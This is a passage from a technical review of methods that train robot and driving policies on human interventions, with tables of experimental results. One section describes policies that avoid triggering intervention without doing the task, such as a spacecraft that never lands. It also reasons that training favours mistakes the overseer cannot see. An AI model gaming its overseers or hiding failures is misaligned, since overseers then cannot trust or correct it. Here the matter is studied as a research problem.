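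Late intervention also harms methods that ignore the moments when nobody steps in, because late corrections show how to avoid the crash but not the drift that led to it. On a simulated humanoid overseen by a program, HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 when interventions were prompt and 3,343 when they were late, with the same amount of expert data.

Zhu and colleagues propose asking overseers how late they were. After each intervention, the overseer gives a rating α from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash that was already unavoidable). The method then learns a cost from pairs of driving segments. It assumes that a segment that caused an intervention was worse than one that didn't, but only if the overseer was at least as tolerant during the segment that caused it. This avoids treating a distracted overseer's inaction as proof that the driving was better than driving an alert overseer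 had corrected. On the motorway, the resulting car covered 928 units and failed in 34% of tests. It still covered 706 units when the ratings were replaced with the tolerance levels that overseers had been asked to aim for.

Lapses in attention may do less harm than blind spots. If an overseer misses 60% of one kind of mistake at random, the other 40% still lead to takeovers. Good driving leads to takeovers far less often, so the method can learn that the mistake is bad. But if the overseer can never see the mistake, such as a wheel scraping the kerb on the far side of the car, every example in the log counts as acceptable, and more data makes the method more confident without making it more accurate. The same happens with slow failures, such as harsh braking that wears out the brakes over several months, because they don't cause an intervention at the time.

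Operators also apply different standards. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, novices said they waited for obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping, while experienced participants said they stepped in because it was exploring inefficiently. When nobody stops a wandering robot, an expert might have found its behavior acceptable, or a novice might not have noticed anything wrong. Interventions don't always show clear disapproval either. One experienced participant thought the robot might have corrected itself if given longer. When Spencer and colleagues used an expert program whose scores varied greatly between similar-looking states, both EIL and HG-DAgger plateaued at a lower level than they otherwise might have.

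### Avoiding intervention without doing the task

Even a perfectly alert overseer can leave a policy with too little guidance. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* gives the example of a simulated spacecraft that has to land. The overseer steps in only if the spacecraft descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained with RLIF never caused an intervention because it stayed away from the ground.

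All policies that never trigger an intervention are equally good under RLIF's reward. Only the best policy meets that standard when the overseer objects to every departure from the best action, but a large set of policies meets it when the overseer objects only near failure, and many of them don't do the task. These policies can differ freely in ordinary states.

The study's remedy, called RIFT, keeps the policy close to an earlier one. It maximises the discounted sum over time of

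−φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π(s) ‖ π₀(s)),

where φ is the probability of an intervention, π₀ is the earlier policy, and ω sets how much departures from it count. Where no action would lead to an intervention, only the second term matters and the policy keeps its old behaviour. With RIFT, the spacecraft landed. RIFT also coped with delayed interventions, which made RLIF worse. But it relies on the earlier policy for everything that the overseer leaves open. When the researchers started from a policy that had itself learned only to avoid interventions, and that landed about half the time, RIFT made almost no difference.

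The spacecraft example shows that a policy can satisfy its overseer without doing its job. It doesn't show a policy learning to fail where its overseer can't see, and the study used no human overseers. We can only infer that a policy would learn this. If a mistake gets a reward of −1 when the overseer can see it and 0 otherwise, training will favour hidden mistakes whenever the policy can find them and they are no harder than doing the task properly. In the peg and cloth tasks, where RLIF worked well with a human, anyone watching could see whether the robot had succeeded.

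### Other people's corrections change what an overseer sees

An overseer can judge only the situations the robot gets into, and these depend on who trained it before. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, measured this effect by simulating a robot that three scripted users correct in turn. The users disagreed about things like which of two gaps in a wall the robot should go through. To find out what one user had changed, the researchers reran the whole history without that user.

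When users took full control, one user's presence had a small but real effect on the others' corrections. The others stepped in about as often with that user present, but in slightly different places and for slightly different reasons. Repeating the remaining sessions in their original order produced the same robot as if the user had never taken part, to within the random variation of training. Deleting the user's data and retraining on everything else at once did not, mainly because it lost the order of training. It failed by the same amount in a control experiment where no user's corrections depended on anyone else's.

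Removal was harder when users only nudged the robot. The recorded action was then

a = (1 − α) · a_robot + α · a_user,

with α here being the strength of the nudge. At α = 0.3, 70% of each recorded correction is the robot's own action, which the removed user had helped to shape. For nudges of between 20% and 60%, no method that they tested recovered the right robot. Recalculating each correction from the user's true preference restored some of the right habits but barely brought the robot's actions closer to the target, because the removed user had also changed which situations the others corrected.

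Replaying old corrections can also preserve a habit. After one user with harmful preferences left, the robot's extra use of that user's favourite gap fell from 66 percentage points to 10 over eight rounds in which everyone else opposed it. When the researchers deleted the user's corrections from the replay data, the extra use fell to 1 point.

Pathak and Krishna studied corrections, but the same dependence should apply to methods that learn from the absence of corrections. If one user has already taught the robot to take the lower gap, a second user who prefers that gap has no reason to step in. EIL would record the second user's inaction as approval of the route, although that user never had to choose it.

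## Can offline reinforcement learning cope with data from near failure?

An overseer's inaction is weak evidence that the policy acted well, but a log can also record how each run turned out. *Offline reinforcement learning* uses these outcomes to evaluate every recorded action, including the uncorrected ones in ordinary states. It learns "offline", from a fixed dataset, so it can't try an action to see what happens. The main difficulty with data gathered near failure is that an overseer's rescues change the outcomes.

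### Values, and guesses about missing actions

A *reward* is a score for each step, such as 1 when the car reaches its destination and 0 otherwise. The *value* V(s) of a state is the expected total reward from that state on under a given policy. With this reward and no discount for time, V(s) is the chance of arriving. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the car first takes action a and then follows the policy. The *advantage* of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state.

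Many methods learn Q by making it consistent from one step to the next. If the car took action a in state s, received reward r and ended up in state s′, the training target for Q(s, a) is

r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor and a′ is the action that the new policy would take in s′. The log may not contain a′, and then the network has to guess its value.

Suppose five actions in s′ are each worth 0.5 and the log contains only one of them. The network estimates the others at 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. These estimates are right on average, but a policy that picks the highest estimate will choose the action rated 0.7, and the error then passes back to the estimate for every action that leads to s′. A system that could practise would try the action and find that it is worth only 0.5.

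There are two usual remedies. One is to penalise unfamiliar actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does this by pushing down the estimates for actions that look good, and pushing up the estimates for recorded ones. The other is to keep the new policy close to whatever policy produced the data. Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, write most of these methods in one general form, which maximises

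J(π) − α · E_D[C(s, a)].

J(π) is the estimated total reward of policy π, C is a penalty for departing from the recorded action a in state s, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A simple choice for C is the squared distance between the policy's action and a.

The average E_D covers only states in the dataset, so these remedies help more with missing actions than with missing states. The penalty keeps the policy close to the actions recorded in a state, but a state missing from the log has no recorded action to stay close to. If a car's log contained only corrections, either remedy would keep its steering sensible near the edge of the lane, but the policy would still have to extrapolate in the middle, much as it does with behavioural cloning.

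A full log covers the middle of the lane thoroughly, but nearly all the actions there are the policy's own, so both remedies keep the new policy close to the old one in ordinary states. As with IWR, this protects existing skill, but it limits improvement to choosing among the slightly different actions the old policy happened to take.

### How rescues distort values

Suppose a car near the edge of the lane would recover and arrive 20% of the time if left alone. Overseers always take over there, and 95% of the rescued trips succeed. A value function fitted to the log will give the edge state a value of 0.95. This is correct for the policy and overseer together, but the state's value under the policy alone is 0.20.

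Now suppose that the car can either cut a bend, which takes it to the edge, or follow the lane, which succeeds 90% of the time. Cutting the bend looks better in the log, by 0.95 to 0.90. A policy that learns this will do badly once nobody is there to correct it.

The distortion also affects ordinary driving. Suppose trips that avoid the edge succeed 99% of the time, and careful steering leads to the edge on 10% of trips and sloppy steering on 20%. Without an overseer, careful steering succeeds 91.1% of the time and sloppy steering 83.2%. With rescues, the rates are 98.6% and 98.2%. The gap shrinks from 7.9 percentage points to 0.4, so the log contains about a twentieth of the signal that would teach the car to steer carefully in the middle of the lane.

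Engineers can treat the rescue in several ways:

| Treatment of the rescue | Value of the edge state | Better choice at the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Count the final outcome | 0.95 | Cut it |
| End the run at the takeover and count it as a failure | 0 | Follow the lane |
| Count the outcome but subtract 0.3 for the takeover | 0.65 | Follow the lane |
| Estimate the policy's own chances | 0.20 | Follow the lane |

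Ending the run at a takeover is simple, but it treats every takeover as a complete failure, including those where a nervous overseer stepped in and the car would have been fine. It also needs an explicit penalty for the takeover if each step has a negative reward. If the reward is −1 per step until the task is finished, a run that ends at a takeover after 40 steps scores −40, which is better than finishing the task in 100 steps.

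A penalty keeps the rest of the run in the data, but the right size for it varies from state to state. In this example, a penalty of 0.75 would bring the edge state down to its true value, but a milder state where the policy alone succeeds 60% of the time would need only 0.35. RLIF relies entirely on such a penalty, so its spacecraft could avoid interventions, and therefore the penalty, by never landing.

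The last option treats the policy and the overseer as separate controllers. *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference in terms of the training target. If a′ is the next action in the log, Q describes the mixture of people and old policies that produced the log, whereas sampling a′ from the current policy makes Q describe that policy. But an overseer who always takes over at the edge leaves no record of what the policy would have done there. Q's estimate for the missing action then has no data behind it, so overestimation becomes a risk again, and the true figure of 0.20 can be found only by letting the car fail.

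In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied the related question of whether interruptions teach a learner to seek or avoid being interrupted. They proved that Q-learning, whose target uses the best next action instead of the one taken, doesn't have this bias in the long run. Sarsa, which uses the action taken, needs a small change to get the same property. The proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. A fixed log from a car whose overseer always steps in at the edge of failure doesn't meet that condition.

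### Sirius: when every run succeeds

Liu and colleagues tested offline reinforcement learning on the intervention data that Sirius had collected. They used implicit Q-learning, which learns values only from recorded actions, so it avoids estimating the values of actions missing from the data. It then copies the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage.

The rewards were 1 for finishing the task, 0.25 for each state during an intervention, −0.25 for each state in the pre-intervention segment, and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues chose these numbers to imitate Sirius's weights, and they worked better than a reward for success alone. But the policies trained on them did worse than those from Sirius's weighted cloning on all four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot.

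Liu and colleagues suggest that the values were hard to learn because the log held only runs that eventually succeeded. The operator rescued every run that would have failed. If the only reward is 1 for success and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a state 100 steps before the end has a value of 0.37 and a state 120 steps before the end has a value of 0.30. The value function therefore learns how long the operator and policy together will take to finish, but little about where the policy would fail without help.

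The extra rewards may also have caused problems. Discounted to the start of Sirius's 15-step pre-intervention segment, the penalties total about −3.5, and a 20-step intervention adds about 3.9. Getting into trouble and being rescued therefore gives a slightly positive total reward whenever the human stays in control for 18 steps or more.

This result comes from one algorithm with one set of rewards. It is reasonable evidence that a value function fitted to rescued runs must account for the rescue in some way, but weaker evidence against offline reinforcement learning in general, because later systems changed both the rewards and the data.

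### Two studies of lopsided datasets

In 2023, two groups tested what happens when an offline dataset is badly unbalanced. Neither studied human interventions, but their datasets had similar gaps.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) varied which states the data covered. Their main test was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk to a target in a maze. The original dataset for the medium-sized maze had about 6,000 recorded steps close to the target. They built four harder versions with 800, 300, 90 and 21 such steps, each with more than 80,000 steps near the start. When the number of steps near the target dropped from 800 to 90, CQL's score fell from about 60 to 20, and the score of TD3+BC, which adds a cloning penalty, fell from about 20 to 0. With only 21 steps near the target, every method failed.

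A smaller experiment shows one reason. A program crossed a grid of four rooms, making mostly bad moves in the first room, where data was plentiful, and nearly perfect ones in the last, where data was scarce. No single strength of CQL's penalty on unfamiliar actions suited both rooms. With a weak penalty, CQL found its way out of the first room but got lost in the last. With a penalty four times as strong, it copied the good moves in the last room but also the bad ones in the first.

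The data in a supervised robot's log is distributed in much the same way, with many ordinary states where the policy's actions are mediocre and a few dangerous states where a human's actions are better. This suggests that the penalty should be stronger near failure, where the data is scarce and comes from an expert, and weaker in ordinary states. If an engineer keeps only the corrections, the pattern reverses, and the penalty has no data to work from in ordinary states.

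Prioritised replay, a standard technique that trains more often on the steps the value function predicted worst, made CQL perform worse. Jiang and colleagues argue that changing how often each step appears also changes which policy the data seems to come from, so the learner stays close to the wrong policy. Their own method looks up ten similar states in a second, larger dataset and adds their average to the network's input. It had the best final score on 10 of 12 tasks, though it also failed when only 21 steps near the target were left. It needs a supply of states from elsewhere, the same condition that limits reweighting.

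Hong and colleagues varied the quality of the runs instead. They mixed runs by a random policy with runs by a better one, which supplied 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the data. They did this for four simulated walking robots, two grades of better policy and two kinds of starting position, which made 64 datasets, and added eight smaller ones for a total of 72. When most runs are poor, staying close to the data means copying poor actions, and standard methods barely improved on the average run.

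Their method learns a weight w(s, a) for each recorded step to maximize the weighted average reward. A second term requires the weights to be consistent with a single policy, so that weighted arrivals in a state match weighted departures from it. Without that term, the method could put all the weight on the moment of success and none on the steps that led there. All three offline algorithms they tried performed better with these weights than with uniform sampling.

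The gains over simpler methods were clearest when runs began in many different places. In that case, simply favouring runs with high total reward goes wrong, because a bad policy also scores well when it starts next to the goal. Hong and colleagues call such starting points lucky initial states. A human rescue gives a supervised policy the same kind of luck. If the human puts the car back in the middle of the road with a short distance to go, the run ends well, and a filter that keeps successful runs will also keep the driving that made the rescue necessary.

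Both studies used fixed datasets. The robot systems that followed in 2025 and 2026 collect new runs after each round of training, which helps cover states missing from the data but makes it harder to tell how much the value function contributes.

### RECAP: human corrections always count as good

RECAP is a training method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) used it to improve a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In each round, the robot first attempts the task, sometimes with a human who can take over. A value function then trains on all the data collected so far. Finally, the policy trains on the same data, with each action labeled good or bad.

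The reward is −1 per step, 0 for finishing successfully, and a large negative number for failing. The value of a state is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left until success. The advantage of an action comes from comparing the value now with the value 50 steps (one second of movement) later. If the robot appears to be 400 steps from finishing, and 50 steps later appears to be 330 steps away, the advantage is 400 − 330 − 50 = 20, because it made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps.

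The highest-scoring actions, about 40% of the robot's total (about 10% on the easiest laundry task), get the label "positive", and the rest get "negative". The policy learns to produce both kinds of action, given the label. When the robot is working, the label is always "positive". The poor actions stay in the training data, so the policy still trains on the states where they happened, but it learns to associate those actions with the "negative" label.

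Human corrections are an exception, because RECAP labels them positive regardless of the value function's estimate. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. That is a strong assumption, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers often set the robot back. Still, the automatic positive label has an advantage, because a good first move in a rescue may look like a step backwards, and a value function trained on few such states could easily rate it as bad.

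RECAP's value function describes a mixture of controllers, so rescues can still distort it. If a rescued run counts as a success, a mistake that a human fixes in ten seconds only adds 500 steps, while the same mistake in an unsupervised run incurs the full failure penalty. Including unsupervised runs reduces this distortion. For a box-folding task, each round had 600 unsupervised runs and 360 runs with interventions. If both kinds of run reached the edge state in the earlier example equally often, its estimated value would fall from 0.95 to about 0.48, still more than twice the true value.

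In the main results, the robot's output in successful tasks per hour more than doubled for making espresso and for folding varied laundry, and its failure rate roughly halved. The experiments give some idea of where such gains come from:

- **T-shirts and shorts.** The team used no corrections at all. After two rounds of 300 unaided runs each, output had risen by 50%. Most of the second round's gain was in speed, since success was already above 90%.
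- **A collar that had to face up.** From a starting position that often caused the earlier policy to fail, two rounds of 600 unaided runs raised success to 97%, again without corrections.
- **Boxes.** This task used both kinds of run. Output fell after the first round and reached about twice its original level after the second.

RECAP can evidently work without corrections. How much they contributed to the box task is unknown, because nobody trained the same task with and without them. How much the value function contributed is also uncertain. Two other ways of using advantages did much worse than RECAP on the same T-shirt data, but nobody compared RECAP with a method that simply copied the successful runs.

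The T-shirt result matters for ordinary states, because overseers rarely take over from a robot that is folding correctly but slowly. Amin and colleagues likewise write that corrections alone are "unlikely to fix all issues" and can't improve something as subtle as overall speed. A reward of −1 per step, by contrast, provides a signal in every state the robot visits, including ordinary ones.

### ALOE: valuing the current policy

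Yang and colleagues designed ALOE to remove the mixture from the value function. When a robot is about to fail, the operator stops it, and the system marks that segment as a failure. The human then completes the task from the same point. This part is stored separately, so the human's success doesn't directly raise the value of the mistake.

ALOE's training target covers 50 steps at a time and then depends on what the current policy would do next. Two networks estimate Q, and ALOE uses the lower estimate. In a test on unfamiliar objects, this gave 70% success, compared with 45% using the average, so caution about unfamiliar actions seems to matter a great deal here. The policy then trains directly only on recorded actions, copying them with more weight on those that score higher than its usual choice.

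The other methods in the comparison were cloning of successful data, which Yang and colleagues call DAgger, and advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which uses values for the mixture. They also ran their own version of RECAP on one task. Each figure comes from 60 trials:

| Method | Packing a phone | Folding laundry | Sorting products | Phone assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 5% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
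| Cloning of successes | 43% | 43% | 82% | 55% |
| AWR | 65% | 52% | 80% | 80% |
| RECAP | – | – | – | 70% |
| ALOE | 80% | 59% | 87% | 95% |

Much of the improvement came without any value function. Cloning alone raised sorting from 5% to 82%, because each round added fresh runs and human help. On phone assembly, value functions made a clear difference. All the methods began with the same policy, so their first round of data should have been similar. After that round, cloning reached 20%, while the three methods with value functions reached 55% to 65%. ALOE's lead over AWR appeared only in later rounds, after their policies had diverged.

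The distortion in a mixture's values seems to affect their size more than their order. On new runs by the current policy, both value functions ranked outcomes about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.93 for ALOE and 0.91 for AWR. The ordinary correlation, which also depends on the sizes of the differences, was 0.96 for ALOE and 0.76 for AWR. Similarly, in the steering example, sloppy driving still scored worse than careful driving in the log, but the gap was much too small.

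Training with mixture values can also work worse than training with no values. When the sorting robot handled objects it hadn't seen before, AWR succeeded 39% of the time, plain cloning 63%, and ALOE 69%. In a less conclusive ablation on laundry, replacing ALOE's values with mixture values also lowered success, from 59% to 45%, with a margin of error of about six points on each figure.

Every method used human help, so we can't tell from the results what corrections added. The help was also much broader than a brief rescue near failure. On phone assembly, the human was in control for 81% of the recorded frames early on and 6% at the end. Since the operator finished the task after each failure, the early data was closer to demonstrations and included plenty of ordinary work.

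### BEE: corrections as a limit on exploration

*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small network to adjust its actions. The robot performs the large model's proposed action ã plus the small network's adjustment. The small network is trained to produce adjustments with a high Q, subject to a penalty for moving far from ã and a constraint learned from human corrections.

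A separate *correction model* predicts how a human would change the proposal. It gives an average corrected action â and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of movement, such as one joint of the arm. The constraint is

(1/D) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ ε,

where D is the number of dimensions and ε is 0.3 on the phone-charging task. Suppose that people correct one joint consistently, with a σ of 0.5, and another loosely, with a σ of 1.5. A departure of 0.5 from the human's average adds 1 to the sum for the first joint and about 0.11 for the second. The robot has to follow people closely where they agree and is freer to experiment where they don't. The threefold difference is realistic, since human corrections on the phone-charging task varied by about that much between joints.

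Every method started with the same fine-tuned model and had the same number of robot runs, 90 on each real task and 45 in simulation. About 20 of these runs went into corrections collected in advance for the two methods that use them, BEE and RLT. RLT also learns values from the robot's own runs and human takeovers, but it puts the human's action in place of the large model's proposal. DSRL learns values without any corrections:

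| Method | Phone charging | Hanging a snack packet | Aligning cloth | Placing a bowl (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 0% | 37% | 28% |
| DSRL | 93% | 13% | 32% | 30% |
| RLT | 58% | 22% | 73% | 77% |
| BEE | 100% | 85% | 90% | 90% |

Like BEE, RLT had values, fresh data and corrections, so most of BEE's lead over RLT probably comes from how BEE uses the corrections. This is the clearest evidence among the three systems that corrections can contribute a lot. But they may mainly save time, since RLT reached 97% on phone charging with about three times as much online data.

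Zhao and colleagues also tried copying the corrections directly, using DAgger, and success on phone charging fell from 90% to 63%. Inconsistent corrections are a more likely explanation than the robot forgetting its ordinary skills, because the test scored only the final, delicate phase of the task, where the operators had made most of their corrections. In BEE's ablations, training the small network on raw corrections also worked much worse than using them as a constraint.

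The starting model also mattered. Two other methods that learned their policies from scratch never succeeded on the snack or bowl task, and the human had to stay in control over 90% of the time.

BEE could still carry the skew of its corrections into ordinary states. The correction model trains only on moments when a human took over, but BEE also applies the constraint to data from the robot's unaided work. In an ordinary state, the model predicts a correction even though no human chose to make one. If it has learned that people usually push the arm to the left, the constraint may pull the arm left even when the original proposal was fine. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted uncertainty is less reliable where corrections are sparse. The penalty for leaving the large model's proposal should limit the damage. In phone charging and cloth aligning, the corrections can't spoil the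 approach, because the unchanged large model still performs it and the small network takes over only for the final phase.

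## How well do the resulting policies perform in ordinary states?

Side effects like BEE's are hard to check because most studies report only one success rate per task. A few measure performance in ordinary operation separately, or publish enough detail to work it out. In those studies, policies trained on corrections alone usually got worse at ordinary operation, sometimes drastically. Policies that also trained on ordinary data mostly kept their skill, and some improved.

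### RECALL: corrections with and without the old data

In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) ran the most detailed test. They trained the vision-language-action model π0-FAST on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, and ran it 50 times on each of ten tasks. It succeeded in 59.8% of the 500 runs.

Karli and Fitzgerald then collected new data for five tasks that the model did badly. A monitoring program flagged moments when the model seemed to need help. For each run, they reset the simulator to the first flagged state and recorded an expert finishing the task from there. For comparison, they recorded the same number of ordinary demonstrations of the same tasks from the beginning.

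The table shows success rates for the best checkpoint (saved version) of each training run:

| Training data | All ten tasks | Five corrected tasks | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| All old data, plus ordinary demonstrations | 60.2% | 33.2% | 87.2% |
| All old data, plus recovery data | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |
| Old data for the ten tasks, plus recovery data | 68.6% | 47.2% | 90.0% |
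| Old data for the five corrected tasks, plus recovery data | 63.2% | 42.8% | 83.6% |
| Recovery data alone | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| Recovery data alone, very low learning rate | 62.8% | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| Recovery data alone, weight consolidation | 61.4% | 32.0% | 90.8% |

Adding the recovery recordings to the old data helped far more than adding the same number of ordinary demonstrations. But when trained on the recordings alone, the policy succeeded only once in 250 attempts at the corrected tasks, compared with 80 times before. Recording from every flagged state, instead of only the first, produced more data but an even worse policy, with a success rate of zero on the corrected tasks and 32.4% on the others.

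A difference in how the runs rescaled their data exaggerates the gap. The model rescales robot positions and movements using statistics from its training data. The recovery-only runs kept the old statistics, while the main runs that included old data used newly calculated ones. When Karli and Fitzgerald kept the old statistics for both, training on old and recovery data together reached 61.6%, still more than twice the 28.4% from recovery data alone. But with those statistics, using ordinary demonstrations in place of recovery data did almost as well, at 60.6%.

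### Why the corrected tasks failed almost every time

The policy did worst on the tasks it had just practised, probably because every test began at the start of a task, while the recovery recordings began partway through. Suppose the task is to put a mug in a cupboard, and the monitor flags the moment when the gripper closes beside the handle. The recording then shows the robot gripping the mug again, carrying it and putting it down, but not approaching it. After enough training, the policy may respond to the instruction with movements from the middle of the task, even when the arm is still at its starting position. The instructions for the other five tasks never appear in the new data, so the policy keeps more of its old response to them.

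Karli and Fitzgerald blame the narrowness of the data in general. They did not test the policy from the flagged states, and good performance there would support this explanation.

A general loss of skill could be a simpler explanation for the 0.4%. Both groups of tasks fell by about 31 percentage points, and the corrected tasks started at only 32%.

One run included old demonstrations for only the corrected tasks, which supplied the missing beginnings. Success on those tasks rose to 42.8%, and success on the other five rose from 56.4% to 83.6%, although the training data included nothing from them. Much of the damage to the other five tasks may therefore have come from the lack of ordinary starts of any kind. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different scaling statistics.

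The last two rows of the table show attempts to protect old skills without replay. One used a learning rate a thousand times lower than the normal peak. The other, *elastic weight consolidation*, adds a penalty for changing parameters that matter to old tasks:

λ · Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)².

Here θⱼ is a parameter of the network, θ₀ⱼ is its value before the new training, and Fⱼ is an estimate of how much the old behaviour depends on that parameter. Calculating F requires some reference data, so this method, too, needs some of the old data.

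Both approaches preserved performance on the other tasks but barely improved it on the corrected ones. The best checkpoint with the low learning rate came after only 100 steps, so that policy was probably almost the same as the original.

### CR-DAgger: a small policy that adjusts the old one

Another option is to leave the old policy unchanged and add a small one that adjusts it, as BEE does. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (CR-DAgger; Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared this with fine-tuning and retraining on two real-robot tasks: standing up books that were lying flat on a shelf, and fitting a thin belt around two pulleys.

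Each base policy learned from 150 demonstrations. The team then collected 50 episodes in each of three ways: complete new demonstrations from difficult starting positions, full takeovers, and gentle pushes on a handle while the policy kept running.

| Update | Books | Belt |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning on the new data alone | 10% | 5% |
| Retraining from scratch on old and new data | 38% | 25% |
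| Added policy with force sensing, trained on pushes | 100% | 70% |

The fine-tuning and retraining figures are averages over the three kinds of data, with 20 trials for each kind. Retraining therefore led to one fewer success in 60 trials on the book task and three more on the belt task. Xu and colleagues think the corrections had little influence because the original data greatly outnumbered them.

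Fine-tuning made the robot's movements noisy, and the robot soon drifted into unfamiliar positions, such as holding its fingers too high above the book. The data's skew towards failure can't be the whole reason, because the book policy fine-tuned on complete demonstrations also did worse than the base policy. The fine-tuned book policies succeeded in about 6 of 60 trials, so that one succeeded in at most about 6 of its 20. Fine-tuning on a small new dataset seems to do harm even when the recordings cover whole tasks.

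The added policy outputs a target force as well as a position adjustment. If it trains only on moments when someone was pushing, it may learn to push all the time.

Xu and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. For the books, they kept the moments when nobody pushed and labelled them as zero adjustment. For the belt, the operator held the handle throughout 15 of the 50 episodes, and the system recorded the whole run as a correction, even where the adjustment was tiny or zero. They found that the first method suits a more reliable base policy. This makes sense because a zero label treats the operator's inaction as approval, and a policy that usually fails will make many mistakes before anyone reacts.

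Their sampling test on the book task fits this account. It compared uniform sampling with two schemes that sampled some moments four times as often. Extra samples from just after the start of an intervention gave the best policy, while extra samples from both before and after the start lowered the success rate. Just before an intervention, the robot is already going wrong but the label is still zero, so those samples teach the added policy to do nothing when it should act. Sirius gives such samples no weight for a similar reason.

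A towel-folding experiment suggests that including the seconds before a correction can also harm ordinary performance. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) added recordings in which a robot got into trouble and a person rescued it. Success from ordinary starts fell from 40% to 0% when the recordings included the mistake, but stayed at 40% when they were trimmed to begin with the rescue. The main real-robot tests had only ten trials per task, so this difference is suggestive at best. The trimmed recordings also didn't improve success under deliberate disturbance, which stayed at 20%.

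Several things other than the zero labels contributed to CR-DAgger's large gains. Xu and colleagues did not test the added policy without those labels, so the labels' effect is unknown. Force sensing clearly mattered, because without it an added policy completed only 35% of the book trials, fewer than the base policy. The best method without force sensing reached 55% on the books and 50% on the belt.

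Updating the added policy repeatedly could also make it fail. When the team trained it on 20 episodes and then updated it after every ten more, the operator had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy failed every book trial. A policy trained in a single update on 50 episodes succeeded in every trial.

*RoboRecover* (2026) further separates recovery from ordinary control by using a second policy, which takes over for 30 steps after a deviation and then returns control to the original policy. Ordinary behaviour should change only if the second policy takes over when nothing is wrong.

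### Corrections that improved ordinary navigation

The policies in RECALL and CR-DAgger had plenty of room to improve. Kong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers in Navigation?*, started with one that already worked well. To complete a task, a simulated robot had to finish within half a metre of a given point, with no collisions indoors and at most two outdoors. After 12,000 training steps, the policy completed 232 of 240 indoor tasks and 211 of 225 outdoor ones.

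The team let the policy run in separate training scenes. Where it strayed, a route-planning algorithm supplied the way back. In two versions of the training, 20% of the samples were corrections from one environment and 80% were ordinary data from the same environment. A third version combined both environments and used 60% corrections. Kong and colleagues also continued training the original policy on ordinary data alone:

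| Further training | Indoor tasks completed, of 240 | Outdoor tasks completed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 232 | 211 |
| Ordinary data, 3,000 more steps | 225 | 205 |
| Ordinary data, 4,000 more steps | 225 | 205 |
| Ordinary data, 9,000 more steps | 227 | 205 |
| With indoor corrections | 240 | 213 |
| With outdoor corrections | 230 | 214 |
| With both | 240 | 212 |

Every test used a fixed task in a scene that the policy had not seen, so the results describe normal operation. The indoor corrections fixed all eight indoor failures without causing new ones. They also didn't teach the robot to take detours, since the benchmark's path score implies that successful indoor runs were about 95.4% efficient before the corrections and 95.8% afterwards. The outdoor gains are one to three tasks and could easily be chance.

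The losses from more ordinary training are harder to interpret. Those runs continued with the original learning-rate schedule, while the correction runs restarted with a lower peak rate. Nobody trained on ordinary data alone at the lower rate, so the difference in learning rate may explain some of the contrast. The experiment shows that corrections can improve a good policy when it also trains on ordinary data, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary data had become harmful.

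Training with outdoor corrections used no indoor data, yet the resulting policy completed only two fewer indoor tasks. This drop is much smaller than the one in RECALL, perhaps because most of the training was still ordinary navigation.

### Driving results by difficulty

Several years earlier, Waymo researchers measured the effect of concentrating on hard cases. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) split more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco into ten-second scenarios. A classifier ranked the scenarios by how likely a planning program was to have a collision or near miss in them. The team then trained separate policies on all the scenarios, the hardest 10% and the hardest 1%.

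They compared behavioural cloning with a method that also used reinforcement learning, with penalties for getting too close to other vehicles or the road edge. A failure is a collision or leaving the road. Progress is the distance covered along the route, relative to the human driver:

| Method and training scenarios | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, hardest half | Failures, all | Progress, all |
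|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all | 6.72% | 5.14% | 4.35% | 99% |
| Cloning, hardest 10% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Cloning, hardest 1% | 7.84% | 6.63% | 6.85% | 94% |
| Combined, all | 2.88% | 2.64% | 3.35% | 95% |
| Combined, hardest 10% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |
| Combined, hardest 1% | 2.96% | 2.69% | 3.38% | 75% |

Cloning on the hardest 10% of scenarios nearly halved failures in hard scenarios and also lowered the overall failure rate. Cloning on the hardest 1% lowered the failure rate in the hardest 1% of test scenarios from 9.74% to 7.66%, but raised it in all three broader test sets. That training set was the smallest, with 40,000 scenarios compared with 6.4 million in the full set, so lack of data may explain much of the increase.

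The overall rate may hide worse performance in easy scenarios. If it is the average of the rates for the harder and easier halves, the policy cloned on all scenarios failed in about 3.6% of the easier half, and the policy cloned on the hardest 10% failed in about 4.6%. Training on the hardest 10% would then have made the policy safer in difficult traffic but slightly less safe in easy traffic. These estimates are rough because the overall and hard test sets came from separate collections of driving, and results varied between training runs.

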